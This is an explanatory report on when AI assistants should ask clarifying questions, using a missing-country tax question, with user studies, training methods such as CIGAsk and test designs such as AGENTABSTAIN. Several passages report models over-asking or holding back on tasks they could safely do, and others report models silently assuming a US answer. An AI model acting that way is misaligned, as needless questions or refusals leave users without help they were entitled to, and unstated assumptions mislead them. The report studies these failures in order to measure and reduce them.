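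People in this experiment therefore responded much more to whether there was any doubt than to how serious a mistake would be. In the tax example, by contrast, the best reply depends on the stakes. The difference may be partly because asking a friend in the same kitchen takes a second, so it's worth doing even when a mistake would be minor, while typing another message to an assistant takes longer. The participants also only imagined the consequences, so the sledgehammer may have seemed less alarming than it would in real life.

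Tsvilodub and colleagues explain their results with expected regret, the amount a person can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. It equals the value of information for a question whose answer would remove all doubt. In their account, higher expected regret makes a person more likely to ask, but never certain to, which allows for people responding differently to the same scene.

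### How people react to being asked

In the most detailed recent experiment, clarifying questions made people more satisfied but also made them check the answer less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the others immediately.

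Each person saw three answers of about 200 words. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one requirement that was still visible on screen. For example, someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week might get a plan in which the lock took two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
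| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Few people found the questions a burden. Participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and 2.8 out of 7 for extra effort. This is close to a best case, because two researchers had selected the best of several candidate questions for each topic, each question came with two ready-made options, and participants were paid.

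People who had answered questions accepted more wrong answers, but also more correct ones, by a similar amount. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. So the questions made people more willing to accept any answer, but not clearly worse at telling good answers from bad. The harm depends on how often the answers are wrong. In the experiment, two out of three answers were wrong, probably a far higher share than a good assistant would get wrong on these tasks.

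People also accepted more of the wrong answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere). The person with the smart lock had said they wanted to install it themselves, and the plan matched that, which may have made the late delivery easier to miss. Similarly, someone who tells an assistant they pay tax in Australia may not check whether the allowances it then lists are Australian.

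It isn't clear whether the questions or the answers that followed caused this. After asking, the assistant tailored those parts of its answer to the user's preferences, so people may have accepted them because they fitted better. Zheng and colleagues suspect both contributed.

The tax example assumed that a question always leads to the right answer. To include this effect, suppose 5% of answers (an invented figure) contain another serious mistake, and asking makes people 13 percentage points more likely to accept it. At an L of 100, this adds 0.05 × 0.13 × 100 = 0.65 to the expected loss from asking, for a total of 1.65. That is still much lower than the expected loss from the alternatives, but the assistant should take extra care over the answer that follows the question.

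The experiment also gives reason to doubt that 80% of users would notice a wrong country. Even without questions beforehand, people said afterwards that they had noticed the specific mistake in only half of the wrong answers. A country named in the first sentence should be easier to spot than a late delivery date in the middle of a plan. But if only half of users noticed the wrong country, the expected loss from stating an assumption would be 1.75 at an L of 10, and asking would be better.

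Older research on web search also found that people can welcome clarification. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) studied panes on a search engine's results page that offered several possible meanings to click on. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the panes than across the search engine overall. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison isn't fully representative. People may have clicked on a pane because it already showed what they wanted.

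An assistant could use the same idea by answering for one country and showing buttons for other countries below the answer. Users who got the right country could ignore the buttons, which would be much less trouble than having to answer a question before getting any help.

*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that short, ambiguous searches benefited most from clarification, and that specific questions worked better than generic ones. So "Which country do you pay tax in?" is probably better than "Could you give me more details?", which leaves the user to work out what is missing.

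### The case against asking often

Every question delays the answer, and an assistant that asks for the user's country may next ask for their age, job or income. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh recommend asking when a legal or administrative question doesn't name a country, but warn that frequent questions could burden newcomers, international students and other multilingual users. Someone who has just arrived in Germany may not know the official terms, or which country's rules apply to a job they started before moving.

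The people who find questions hardest to answer may also lose most from a wrong guess, because they are less likely to recognise it. Suppose a question counts as a loss of 3 for a newcomer instead of 1, and newcomers notice a wrong country only half the time. At an L of 10, the expected loss is 1.10 for a list of three countries, 1.75 for a stated assumption and 3 for a question. At an L of 100, it is still 3 for a question, but rises to 5.60 for the list and 15.25 for the stated assumption. Asking is therefore better for serious matters, even if questions are three times as burdensome for newcomers.

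These figures assume that the list includes the newcomer's country as often as anyone else's, which may not be true. If someone in Berlin asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance, an assistant that chooses countries by language might list mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore but not Germany.

Simple wording can make a question easier to answer. When a user asks about unemployment insurance, the assistant can ask "Which country do you work in?" rather than "Which jurisdiction applies?", because the country where someone works usually determines which rules apply. If the user isn't sure, the assistant can ask where their employer is based or which country's tax office sends them letters.

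Wang and Suresh also suggest that an assistant that doesn't ask could briefly warn that the rules differ between countries, or outline the rules in several. They say an answer for one country should name that country at the start, and that once the user has named a country, the answer should keep to that country's rules. They warn that long comparisons are hard to read, and call for studies of whether these measures help multilingual users notice when the assistant has assumed the wrong country.

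A scope warning on its own is quick to read, but it leaves the user to work out which country the answer applies to. "Rules vary by country" is true for someone in Sydney who has just read an American date, but they can't tell from it that the date is American. "In the United States" takes no longer to read and identifies the country.

### What companies tell their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives much of the same reasoning in words. It says the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The assistant should first look for the missing information in the context or in trusted sources. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and explain what further information would help.

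Two of OpenAI's examples show when it wants an assistant to answer and when it wants it to ask. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different one. When a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it should ask whether they mean the team in San Francisco, New York or Japan, unless it already knows which team the user supports.

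The difference fits the expected-cost calculation. The user may be much more likely to mean one Rochester than the others, and a wrong guess wastes only a short list of colleges. "The giants" has no equally obvious meaning, and a full roster is long and useless to a fan of another team. The Rochester example also shows how easily a US default can enter such guidance. Neither reply mentions the Rochester in England, and the one OpenAI marks as wrong asks only whether the user means New York or Minnesota.

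These examples date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to this guidance, though both updates also included smaller edits. The guidance has the lowest level of authority in the Spec, so developers and users can override it. A developer might do so when the assistant's output goes straight into software, which couldn't answer a question.

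In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The study of research agents by Wen and colleagues suggests that GPT-5.4 fell short when a request was missing its scope. Its reluctance to ask about the scope could be consistent with a preference for attempting an answer, but it usually didn't state an assumption either, so the user had nothing to correct.

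Anthropic gives Claude a simpler rule, which is to attempt an answer even when a request is unclear, and only then ask the user to clarify. The rule appears in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for Anthropic's website and mobile apps from 1 September.

Attempting an answer and then asking can be better than either alone. Suppose the assistant gives the American date, names the country and then asks, "Do you pay tax somewhere else?" If the question raises the share of users who notice a wrong country from 80% to 95%, and the longer reply adds a penalty of 0.2, the expected penalty is about 0.64 when L is 10, lower than for any reply in the first table. When L is 100, it is about 2, twice the penalty for asking first. Anthropic's rule therefore suits everyday questions better than serious ones.

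An answer that assumes a country is more useful if it names the country. On legal and financial questions, the prompt instructs Claude to give factual information and note that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor. It doesn't instruct Claude to say which country's rules it is describing, which would help someone in Sydney reading about American tax more than the disclaimer would.

Anthropic's constitution, its public statement of how Claude should behave, tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. For the tax question, the American interpretation is the most plausible whether the harm from a mistake is 1 or 100, so plausibility alone can't determine whether to ask. The question is also clearly worded, so an assistant that looks only for ambiguous wording could overlook the missing country.

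OpenAI also wants suicide and crisis resources to be "ideally tailored to the user's location". Its example gives American numbers for a user stated to be in the United States. Anthropic tells Claude to give the most accurate and up-to-date resources available. It directs people who need help with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation, because another American helpline has closed. That instruction doesn't mention the user's location, so someone in London could get a current American number instead of a British one.

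Neither instruction covers what to do when the location is unknown. A short addition could be to give a few numbers for the most likely countries, name the country beside each one, and then ask where the person is.

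## How are models trained to ask at the right time?

Models learn to ask when their training rewards a question for the answer it leads to, rather than for how helpful the question looks by itself. Since 2024, researchers have done this with simulated users, each with an intention that the model can discover only by asking. The trained models ask much more often when a request needs a question. Some also ask often when it doesn't, and they often still give a wrong answer after the user replies. No published study seems to have trained a model specifically to ask for the user's country, but the existing methods would need only small changes to do so.

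### Why rating single replies discourages questions

Preference training, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer, may favour direct answers over clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this happens because raters judge one response at a time. A rater can see whether an answer looks complete, but to judge a question, they have to imagine how the assistant would use the user's reply.

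In May 2024, they asked several models "Who is the highest paid football player?", a question whose meaning depends on the user's country. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, who play soccer, and Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Neither model asked which sport the user meant.

Zhang and colleagues describe their explanation as speculation. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that fits it, which found that preference training was correlated with fewer follow-up questions. The correlation doesn't show that the ratings of single replies were the cause.

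### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues simulated the rest of the conversation, so that nobody had to imagine it:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same query.
2. Simulated users reply to each question. There is one user for each correct answer that annotators had found for the query.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
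4. Each of the seven candidates gets a score, which is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
5. The model trains on pairs of candidates, which makes the higher-scoring one more likely.

Suppose three simulated users, in Chicago, London and Sydney, ask the tax question. "31 December" satisfies only the Chicago user, while "Which country do you pay tax in?" leads to the right date for all three. If they ask how many days a leap year has, a direct answer and a clarifying question both satisfy everyone, and the direct answer is preferred when the two tie.

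Only the tie rule counts against asking. If 99 out of 100 simulated users lived in the United States, asking would still score higher, 100 to 99, even though 99 users would have to answer a question that didn't help them.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Google searches and tested them on 1,960 questions from *AmbigQA*. The table shows the results for Llama 3, scored from 0 to 100 on how well the system's answers match the full set of correct ones.

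| Training | How often it asks | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | Never | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Imitates example questions | Always | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Then learns from ratings of single replies | Always | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Then learns from simulated final answers | Always | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 57% of the time | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

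The ratings in the third row came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Its ratings did not help Llama 3 find better questions, and helped the other two models by only 0.7 and 2.4 points. Simulating the final answers scored four to six points higher than this on all three models. This supports the researchers' argument better than the earlier correlation does, although it concerns which question to ask, not whether to ask one.

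Asking raised the score by 11.7 points on clear questions and 12.5 points on ambiguous ones, a surprisingly small difference given that clear questions need no clarification. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models find correct answers in general. But each simulated user knew the right answer, so their replies may have contained hints. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but not those with subtler hints. For example, if an assistant asked "Does your tax year end in spring or winter?", a simulated user who knew the date was 5 April could answer "spring", while a real Londoner who needed to look up the date might not know.

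The version that could choose when to ask gained much less, and it was poor at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its choices matched the annotators' labels on 54% of questions, compared with 51% for a system that asked just as often but at random. The labels are an imperfect standard, because a model may be right not to ask if it couldn't use the reply. Even so, the method improved the questions models asked more than their decisions about when to ask.

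### Learning from the model's own best questions

Earlier in 2024, Andukuri and colleagues had tried a simpler kind of self-training. They gave GPT-4 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, together with a description of the person asking, and had it write an ideal answer for that person. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then saw only the request and questioned a simulated user for up to three turns. It held ten conversations for each pair of person and request, and the researchers scored each one:

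score = log P(ideal answer | request and conversation)

P is the probability that the original, untrained Mistral model gives the ideal answer after reading the conversation. Asking about something that affects the answer raises P, while small talk doesn't. The researchers kept the best of the ten conversations, trained the model on the questions in it, and repeated the process with the improved model. The data covered 25,500 combinations of person and request.

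After two rounds of training, GPT-4 rated the trained model's final answers better than the original model's on 72% of tasks. The figure fell to 65% and 62% when other models played the user, so some of the improvement was specific to the simulated user used in training.

When trained only on questions, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking. The researchers prevented this by also training it on its own answers at the end of each conversation. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model learned to make up personal details, because those answers contained facts that had never come up in the conversation.

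Much of the gain seems to have come from using the replies better rather than from asking better questions. When the original model wrote the final answers after reading the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons. The training also couldn't teach the model when to ask, because the researchers set the length of each conversation at random. They also didn't test whether the model would answer clear requests without asking questions first.

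### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two skills separately. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model through conversations with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who knows what the question was meant to ask. The total reward has three parts:

reward = quality of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + bonus for asking at the right time

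The information gain measures how much the user's reply helps:

information gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

Suppose a user in Sydney asks when the tax year ends, and the model gives "30 June" a probability of 0.1. After the user replies "Australia", the probability rises to 0.6. The information gain is log 0.6 − log 0.1 ≈ 1.79, which adds about 0.54 to the reward. Asking "Could you give me more details?" would probably only make the user repeat the question, so it would add nothing to the reward.

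The same good question gets a smaller reward when the user is in Chicago. If the probability of "31 December" rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the gain is about 0.31, which adds only 0.09 to the reward. The formula therefore gives the largest reward for asking about the country when the model would otherwise have assumed the wrong one, which is useful for reducing its tendency to assume the US.

A copy of the model that doesn't change during training supplies these probabilities. When the researchers let the model being trained score its own questions, the share of ambiguous questions it asked about fell from 87% to 23%.

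The bonus depends on a label that says whether the question is ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test used *PACIFIC*, a set of questions about companies' financial tables. In one case, the user asked for an "operating loss carryforward" and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then found the right figure.

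The table shows results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Version | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked about clear questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.581 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
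| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. Without it, the model also wasted more of its questions, for example by answering them itself before the user could reply.

The model asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, which is a high rate for a dataset where only 16% of questions are ambiguous, although Li and colleagues say the method works without over-asking. Out of 1,000 questions in the full dataset, the model would ask about roughly 140 that needed clarification and 218 that didn't, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. One reason may be that an informative question about a clear request can still earn up to 0.6 for its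 information gain, while the penalty is only 0.3.

The problem depends on the model. When the researchers applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones. At those rates, it would ask roughly 130 useful questions and 26 unnecessary ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between the models could be due to chance.

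CIGAsk also did well when the researchers trained it separately on two other datasets. On one made up mostly of ambiguous Google searches, Qwen2.5 gave exactly the right answer 51% of the time, up from 11% after imitation alone.

On two sets of general questions it had not trained on, the model from the table asked for clarification 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, with the higher rate on Google searches. Its direct answers were about as accurate as before training. Li and colleagues present the low rates of asking as a sign of restraint, but Min and colleagues found that over half of a similar set of searches had more than one plausible answer, so the model may have asked too little on the Google searches.

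### Right to ask, wrong in the end

A model that asks at the right time can still get the answer wrong. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two models on *PACIFIC* by imitation alone. Before training, Llama 3 asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions and Qwen2.5 on 5.3%. The table shows percentages after training.

| Measure | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
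|---|---|---|
| Asked about ambiguous questions | 68.1 | 71.3 |
| Asked about clear questions | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Right final answer after asking about an ambiguous question | 28.4 | 18.0 |
| Right final answer after answering a clear question directly | 38.0 | 35.7 |

Su and Healey conclude that models' main weakness is now understanding and using the user's reply. Their measurements don't establish this, because a model got credit for asking even when it asked the wrong thing. If its question didn't match the expected one, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", which left the model little chance of answering correctly. Su and Healey acknowledge that models may have asked about the wrong missing fact, but they don't report how often this happened.

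The models also got most of the clear questions wrong, so part of the problem was that financial tables are hard for them. CIGAsk did better on the same dataset, with an answer score of 0.768 after asking, almost as high as its overall score. The two studies measure correctness differently, but CIGAsk's result suggests that rewarding the final answer during training helps a model use the reply.

Su and Healey's results also cast doubt on Li and colleagues' claim that imitation doesn't teach a model when to ask. Li and colleagues' imitation-trained model never asked, but it had seen only about 1,300 conversations, as a warm-up for further training. Su and Healey trained Qwen2.5 on the whole dataset, and it asked for clarification on about 71% of the ambiguous questions and hardly any of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 questions with the same mix as before, it would ask for clarification on about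 114 that needed it and only 8 that didn't, compared with 140 and 218 for CIGAsk. Su and Healey's model may therefore be preferable if unnecessary questions are a serious nuisance.

Other evidence suggests that models' weak point is the questions they ask. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) had 50 people play the assistant, questioning a simulated shopper and then picking the product the shopper wanted from a list of 15. The people were right 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the typical model and 37% for the best of 14 models. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, the typical score rose to 49.5%. The models could evidently use good information but were worse than people at getting it. The comparison covers only five products, so the figures are rough.

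Both findings may be right for their own tasks. Picking a product is easy once the shopper has described it, whereas answering a financial question still requires reading a table and often doing a calculation. A missing country is somewhere in between, because the right question is short and nearly always the same, but the answer then depends on a local rule that a small model may not have learned.

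### When users answer only a few questions

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to make the most of a limited number of questions. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of these, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and then had to write its own. Its reward was:

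reward = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details

The model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290 descriptions. It had to ask one question for each hidden detail, though it didn't know how many there were. In one version of the training, the simulated user always answered. In the other, the user could lose patience, with a probability that followed this formula:

P(user answers at most b of B questions) = (b ÷ B)^1.5

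With ten questions allowed, for example, there is about a 35% chance that the user stops after five or fewer.

On 78 new descriptions with patient users, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the training had not simply taught the model to guess better. But the trained model's questions were also 22 to 37 words longer, so it may have been packing several questions into one. Adjusting for the number and length of the messages reduced its advantage to 6 to 17 percentage points.

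Training with impatient users made no clear difference. Even when the test users were impatient, the model trained with patient users did slightly better (69.1% versus 65.9%).

When the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. They had always had a fixed number of questions in training, so they hadn't learned when to stop. The study doesn't show whether they would answer a complete request without asking questions, since every request lacked at least one detail.

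The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, whereas most of the other results come from simulated users alone. Each person tried to recreate six pictures. People answered 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their descriptions also moved about twice as far towards the original. They read and wrote more per question with the trained model, so their effort fell proportionally less than the number of questions.

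Dai and colleagues put the cost of a question directly into the reward. They score how high the model ranks the right product among the 15 candidates, from 0 for last place to 1 for first, and subtract a little for each turn:

reward = 1.5 × ranking score − 0.02 × number of turns

Moving the right product up one place adds about 0.11 to the score, as much as five turns subtract, so this version of the formula penalizes asking only lightly. They used the same formula with other weights to train Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters. When shoppers started with a vague request, the trained model picked the right product 23.6% of the time, up from 15.2%, and used one turn fewer on average. It was confident but wrong in 19% of conversations, down from 53%. But on the five products from the comparison with people, it scored 27.5%, hardly better than the untrained model's 26.6%.

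### A training example for a missing country

A training example for the tax question could combine parts of these methods. It needs the question, a set of simulated users with hidden countries, the right answer for each user, and a reward. Suppose seven of ten users pay tax in the United States, two in the UK and one in Australia. One of the UK taxpayers is on holiday in Sydney. The users know where they live and pay tax, but not when the tax year ends, so they can't give hints as Zhang and colleagues' simulated users could.

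The reward could be 1 for the right date and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question the model asks. These numbers and the model's guesses below are invented.

| First reply | Users who get the right date | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December. | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Could you give me more details? | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Where are you? | 9 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Which country do you pay tax in? | 10 of 10 | 0.90 |

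The vague question scores worse than guessing because it carries a 0.1 penalty and the user only repeats the request. "Where are you?" fails for the British user on holiday, so including a few such travellers in training would teach the model to ask where someone pays tax instead.

The reward also needs a penalty for listing countries. Without one, a reply with dates for three countries would earn 1, and the model would learn to list countries every time. Subtracting 0.02 for each country would give a three-country list 0.94, slightly more than asking, but a 20-country list only 0.60.

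The reward can also reflect the stakes. If 19 out of 20 users were American, guessing would earn 0.95 on average and asking 0.90, so the model would learn to guess. If a wrong answer to a serious question earned −10 instead of 0, the average reward for guessing would fall to 0.45 and asking would be better.

Some training methods would teach the model to assume the United States even with a reward that favours asking. CIGAsk uses GRPO, a method in which the model responds to the same prompt several times and learns to favour responses that score above the group's average. All the responses in a group normally have the same hidden user. If that user is American, "31 December" earns 1 and asking for the country earns 0.9. If the user is British or Australian, the same responses earn 0 and 0.9. Asking scores 0.1 lower in seven groups out of ten and 0.9 higher in the other three, so it should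 win overall.

But standard GRPO also divides the scores in each group by their spread, which makes a difference of 0.1 count as much as a difference of 0.9. The model then learns to guess, because guessing scores higher in seven groups and asking in only three. Pranav M R and colleagues left out this division. A developer could do the same, or put users from different countries in the same group. The CIGAsk bonus would also work, because asking would then earn 1.2 and guessing 0.7 even when the user is American.

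Asking should not become a habit, so the training data also needs cases where it is a waste of time.

| Request | Best first reply |
|---|---|
| When does the tax year end? | Ask for the country |
| I pay tax in Australia. When does the tax year end? | Answer |
| The same question without a country, from a user whose profile says they pay tax in the UK | Answer, and name the UK |
| How many days are there in a leap year? | Answer |
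| How much notice must my employer give me? | Ask for the country, then for the length of service if it matters there |
| A question in Chinese about unemployment insurance, with some of the hidden users working in Germany | Ask for the country |

The last case is there to stop the model from treating a user's language as proof of their country. If every simulated user who wrote in Chinese lived in China, the model would gain nothing by asking where they live.

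Rewarding a model for the right local answer has a drawback for people in small countries. If the model doesn't know a country's rule, it will be wrong whether it asks or not, and asking only lowers its reward. Training could teach it to guess on the topics where it knows little about smaller countries. Letting the model search the web after the user replies would help, as would giving it partial credit for naming the right national authority when it doesn't know the rule.

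### What exists for countries so far

*MAPLE*, by Mukherjee and colleagues, seems to be the closest existing work, but it trains models to use a country that someone supplies, not to ask for one. Its 1,700 paired test questions could still be useful for training, because sources support the answers for both countries in each pair. Three people checked a sample of 50 and accepted 46. A developer could hide the country and have a simulated user reveal it when asked. However, all the questions are in English, and some answers will go out of date because they concern subjects in the news.

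The answer table from Mor-Lan and colleagues could supply many more hidden users per question, in several languages. But there are only 44 questions, so a model might memorise which ones require it to ask. Anyone who trained on them would also need a different test afterwards.

Developers could make more examples from complete requests, as Pranav M R and colleagues did with image descriptions. They could take a question such as "When does the school year start in Japan?", delete the country and give it only to the simulated user. Zhang and Choi used the same method to build *SituatedQA* in 2021, though to test models rather than teach them to ask.

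One of the main difficulties with CIGAsk is that someone has to label every training question as ambiguous or clear. For country questions, a program can do this by using a table of answers by country to check whether the answers differ between the hidden users' countries.

Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk only in English, so it isn't known whether a model that learns to ask in English would also ask when someone in Berlin writes in Chinese or Turkish. Including several languages in the training data would be safer than assuming the behavior will transfer.

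## How should this behaviour be tested?

A test should pose the same question to a model for several users, each with a known country and correct answer. It should also include similar questions that the model can answer without asking for more context, because otherwise a model could do well by asking every time. No published test seems to do all this for countries, but existing studies include most of these elements.

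### One answer key, one country

A test can reward a model for guessing where the test's author lives. If someone in Chicago writes a test that includes "When does the tax year end?" and gives the right answer as 31 December, a model that assumes the United States without saying so gets full marks. A model that answers for the UK, or asks "Which country do you pay tax in?", gets none. If the author lived in London, the UK answer would get full marks and the US answer none, but the model that asked would still get none.

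Writing a separate key for each language, as *XLQA* does, only partly fixes this, because countries share languages.

Many tests have no answer key, so people or models judge which of two replies is better, and they have to imagine who is asking. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied how much judges' verdicts change when they know more about the user. They took 3,580 requests from five test sets. GPT-4o classified 18% of these as missing essential information. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the requests needed context, and language models wrote context for these as questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure.

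The table shows how often judges preferred each of two models, in percent. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who saw the context | People chose GPT-4o | People chose Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges chose GPT-4o | Model judges chose Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 53.0 |
| Only the judges | 40.9 | 50.5 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| The judges and the models replying | 52.8 | 33.0 | 68.1 | 31.8 |

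The first two rows show how context affected the judges alone, because the models wrote their replies without it in both. Model judges switched their preference from Gemini to GPT-4o, while human judges' preferences hardly changed. The last row also reflects how well each model adapted its reply to the context. When only the judges saw the context, model judges changed their overall preference across all three pairs of models in the study, but human judges never did.

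Context also made judges agree more, measured by the average share who gave the most common verdict. When only the judges saw the context, agreement rose from 64–73% to 75–81% among model judges and from 66–71% to 71–75% among people. Three people choosing at random would score 63–75%, depending on how often they called a tie, so the human judges may have agreed little more than they would by chance. Knowing the user's situation evidently doesn't make an open-ended reply easy to judge. Questions with a definite answer in each country avoid much of this difficulty.

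### A right answer for every reading

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) calculated in advance the right answer to each reading of a question. They used questions about Indian mutual funds, whose prices are public. For example, "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has at least two correct answers. Over three years, investors who bought the fund directly earned 14.72% a year, while those who bought through a distributor earned 13.97% because they paid higher fees.

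The researchers count a missing fact only if it would change the answer by more than a set tolerance. They also check whether a reply states the basis for its figure. A model should use the investor's details if it has them. If it doesn't know how the investor bought the fund, it should give both returns and label them. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer.

In one experiment, 11 recent models answered questions that left open how the person had invested. Of 713 answers that gave a figure, 149 assumed one option without saying so. Five models produced 140 of these, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol produced none. However, those two models also extracted the information used for scoring, and the 713 answers include only those they agreed on. The models could also see a table listing the alternatives, whereas the tax-year question contains no hint of other countries.

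In another experiment, the investor's profile omitted whether they lived in India. The fund withholds tax when it pays someone living abroad, which in this case reduced the payment from 552,835 to 536,350 rupees. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the higher figure in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the investor's residency was missing. The researchers had chosen this model because it had failed in earlier trials, so the result shows that the mistake happens, but not how common it is.

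One prompt made a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, compare the question with the available data before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but replies that asked the user something rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to zero. In 21 of 53 cases where clear labels made a question unnecessary, the model still asked one, which a test containing only incomplete questions would have missed.

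### Pairs that catch both mistakes

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools such as email and booking systems. The agent can safely complete one task in each pair. The other is identical except for a single change, such as a missing detail, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent passes only if it handles both correctly.

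An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. If an agent ignores the content and acts with probability p, it passes a pair with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

A test should report how often a model acts correctly when it should act and how often it holds back when it should, as well as the combined score. Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of those it shouldn't, while Claude's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. On pairs with a missing detail, scores ranged from 34% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

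When the missing detail is the user's country, this scoring is too lenient on refusals, which earn as much as a good question. Nobody replies to the question, so the test doesn't show whether it would have led to the right result. The scoring is also too strict, because an agent that states an assumption and goes ahead fails. Failing it makes sense for a bank transfer, but a user can easily correct an answer like "In the United States, the tax year ends on 31 December".

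### One question, six users

A test item about the tax year could have six hidden users, two for each of three languages. In each pair, one user lives where the language is widely spoken and the other doesn't.

| Language of the question | Where the user lives and pays tax | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | London | 5 April |
| English | Berlin | 31 December |
| German | Berlin | 31 December |
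| German | Sydney | 30 June |
| Hindi | Delhi | 31 March |
| Hindi | London | 5 April |

The two users who share a language send identical messages but need different dates, so a model that gives one date without asking can be right for at most three of the six users.

Each user has three conversations with the model:

- They ask "When does the tax year end?" and the model has no information about their location.
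- They ask the same question, and their profile says which country they live and pay tax in.
- They ask "How many months are there in a tax year?" without a location.

The last question is the control. Its answer is 12 in all four countries, so the model doesn't need to ask where the user lives. Because the control is also about tax, it can expose a model that has learned to ask for the country whenever the word "tax" appears.

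The test has four scores:

final correctness = conversations that end with the right answer for the user ÷ all conversations

silent assumptions = first replies that give a date without naming a country ÷ conversations where the country matters and is missing

unnecessary questions = conversations where the model asks for a country it doesn't need ÷ conversations where the country is known or doesn't matter

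average turns = replies the model needs to reach its final answer ÷ all conversations

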